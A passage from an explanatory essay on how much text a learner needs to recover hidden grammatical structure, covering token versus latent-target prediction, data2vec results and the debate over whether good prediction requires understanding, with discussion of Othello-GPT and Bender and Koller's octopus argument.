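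Synonyms have the same effect on the rest of the sentence, so a learner can find them by counting which tokens occur nearby. Having found the first layer of hidden symbols, it can look for synonyms among sequences of those, and so on up the tree. But if it always predicts tokens, the evidence becomes fainter at each layer. A symbol high in the tree influences a distant token only through a chain of random replacements, and each extra link multiplies the number of sentences needed by about *m*. To recover all the hidden layers below the top, a learner needs about

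*v* × *m*ᴸ⁺¹ sentences

Alternatively, the learner can predict hidden symbols instead of tokens. Once it has found one layer, it uses that layer's symbols as the targets for finding the next. The distance between the evidence and the target then stays the same at every layer, so about *v* × *m*³ sentences are enough at any depth, apart from logarithmic factors. The table compares the two approaches for *v* = 16, *m* = 8 and two symbols in each replacement.

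| Hidden layers | Sentence length | Predicting tokens | Predicting hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 tokens | about 520,000 sentences | about 8,000 |
| 6 | 64 tokens | about 34 million | about 8,000 |
| 8 | 256 tokens | about 2.1 billion | about 8,000 |

These figures leave out constants, so only their growth is meaningful. The figure for predicting tokens grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. In this example, it grows only as the cube of sentence length, because deeper trees also produce longer sentences.

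Korchinski and colleagues proved the lower figure for a clustering procedure, assuming among other things that different hidden symbols have clearly different surroundings. They then tested data2vec, which hides some tokens and trains a network to predict the internal numbers that a slowly updated copy of itself produces for them. With four hidden layers, the number of sentences data2vec needed grew roughly as *m* to the power 2.8, close to the predicted 3. A transformer of the same size trained to fill in the hidden tokens followed the steeper law, with a power of 5.

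A network trained to predict internal numbers can succeed by turning every text into the same numbers, a risk that doesn't arise when it predicts text. Hong proves that such a network can do no better on text than guess from overall token frequencies. Korchinski and colleagues argue that data2vec avoids this problem because its targets keep including something it has not yet learned, though they think it might still start turning every text into the same numbers late in training.

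Even with unlimited text, neither method can identify the symbol at the top of the tree. Its *m* possible replacements are synonyms too, but the whole sentence comes from that one symbol, so there is no surrounding text from which to learn this. The learner needs labels for this step, but only about *v* × *m* of them, or 128 in this example. Training on labels from the start would take about *m*ᴸ labelled sentences, a number that also grows exponentially with depth.

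Real language also nests words inside phrases inside sentences, but it differs from this grammar in important ways. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that their trees all have the same shape, that no symbol can contain another of its own kind (in English, a clause can contain another clause), and that each sequence has only one possible parent (in English, "cheap" can be praise or a complaint, depending on the context). The grammar's replacement rules are also random and equally likely, whereas language has many regularities that could make learning easier.

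Sentiment may be an easy case by this measure. A reviewer's opinion directly changes the probability of many individual words, so few steps separate the hidden variable from the text. Irony, or the point of a long argument, might be more like a symbol high in the tree. Nobody has measured how many steps separate real concepts from text. As a first test, Korchinski and colleagues suggest directly comparing data2vec with next-token prediction on growing amounts of text.

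### Does good prediction require understanding?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and co-author of the 2017 sentiment paper, argues that a network has to understand what produced a text to predict it really well. His best-known example is a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the culprit. To predict the name, a reader has to follow the plot and solve the crime.

Li and colleagues trace the philosophical case against this view to the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. They define meaning as the connection between words and something outside language, including what the speaker wants to achieve. They imagine an octopus that taps the cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate one of them. It can keep up small talk, but when the other person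 is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" to actual bears and sticks.

The game experiments are strong evidence against one version of this doubt, that networks only memorise correlations between tokens. When researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match, even when the edited board could not occur in a legal game. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the network as an example of a system that learned a hidden model of the game without seeing the rules or the board.

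But the Othello experiments don't answer Bender and Koller's main point. If we replaced the names of Othello's 60 moves with the names of 60 fruits, the network would learn just as well, because its embeddings start out random. We couldn't tell from the network alone whether it was about discs or fruit. The researchers connected its internal numbers to a board by comparing them with real boards. Othello is also an unusually favourable case, because the moves contain everything needed to reconstruct the position, while a review of a hammock doesn't contain enough to reconstruct the hammock. Part of the dispute is about what "understanding" means. If it means having an internal structure that matches the thing described, these networks have some of it, but if it also requires a connection to the thing itself, the experiments can't show it.

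The orbit network is a problem for Sutskever's claim because it predicted almost perfectly without representing the law that produced its data. He could reply that its training data were too narrow, and that if they had also included measured forces, collisions and falling objects, continuing an ellipse would not have been enough to predict them. That is reasonable, but it limits the claim to networks that predict well across varied text, and it leaves open how well they must predict before a particular concept appears.

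Detective novels present the same difficulty. If there are six suspects and the network gives each an equal probability, its loss on the culprit's name is 2.6 bits. In a novel of 80,000 words, solving the crime would lower the average loss by about 0.00003 bits per word. The true benefit is probably larger, because the culprit's identity also affects earlier scenes, but a network could fail to solve any mystery and still have a loss very close to the best possible. Working out a reviewer's opinion lowers the loss far more, because opinion affects words throughout a review.
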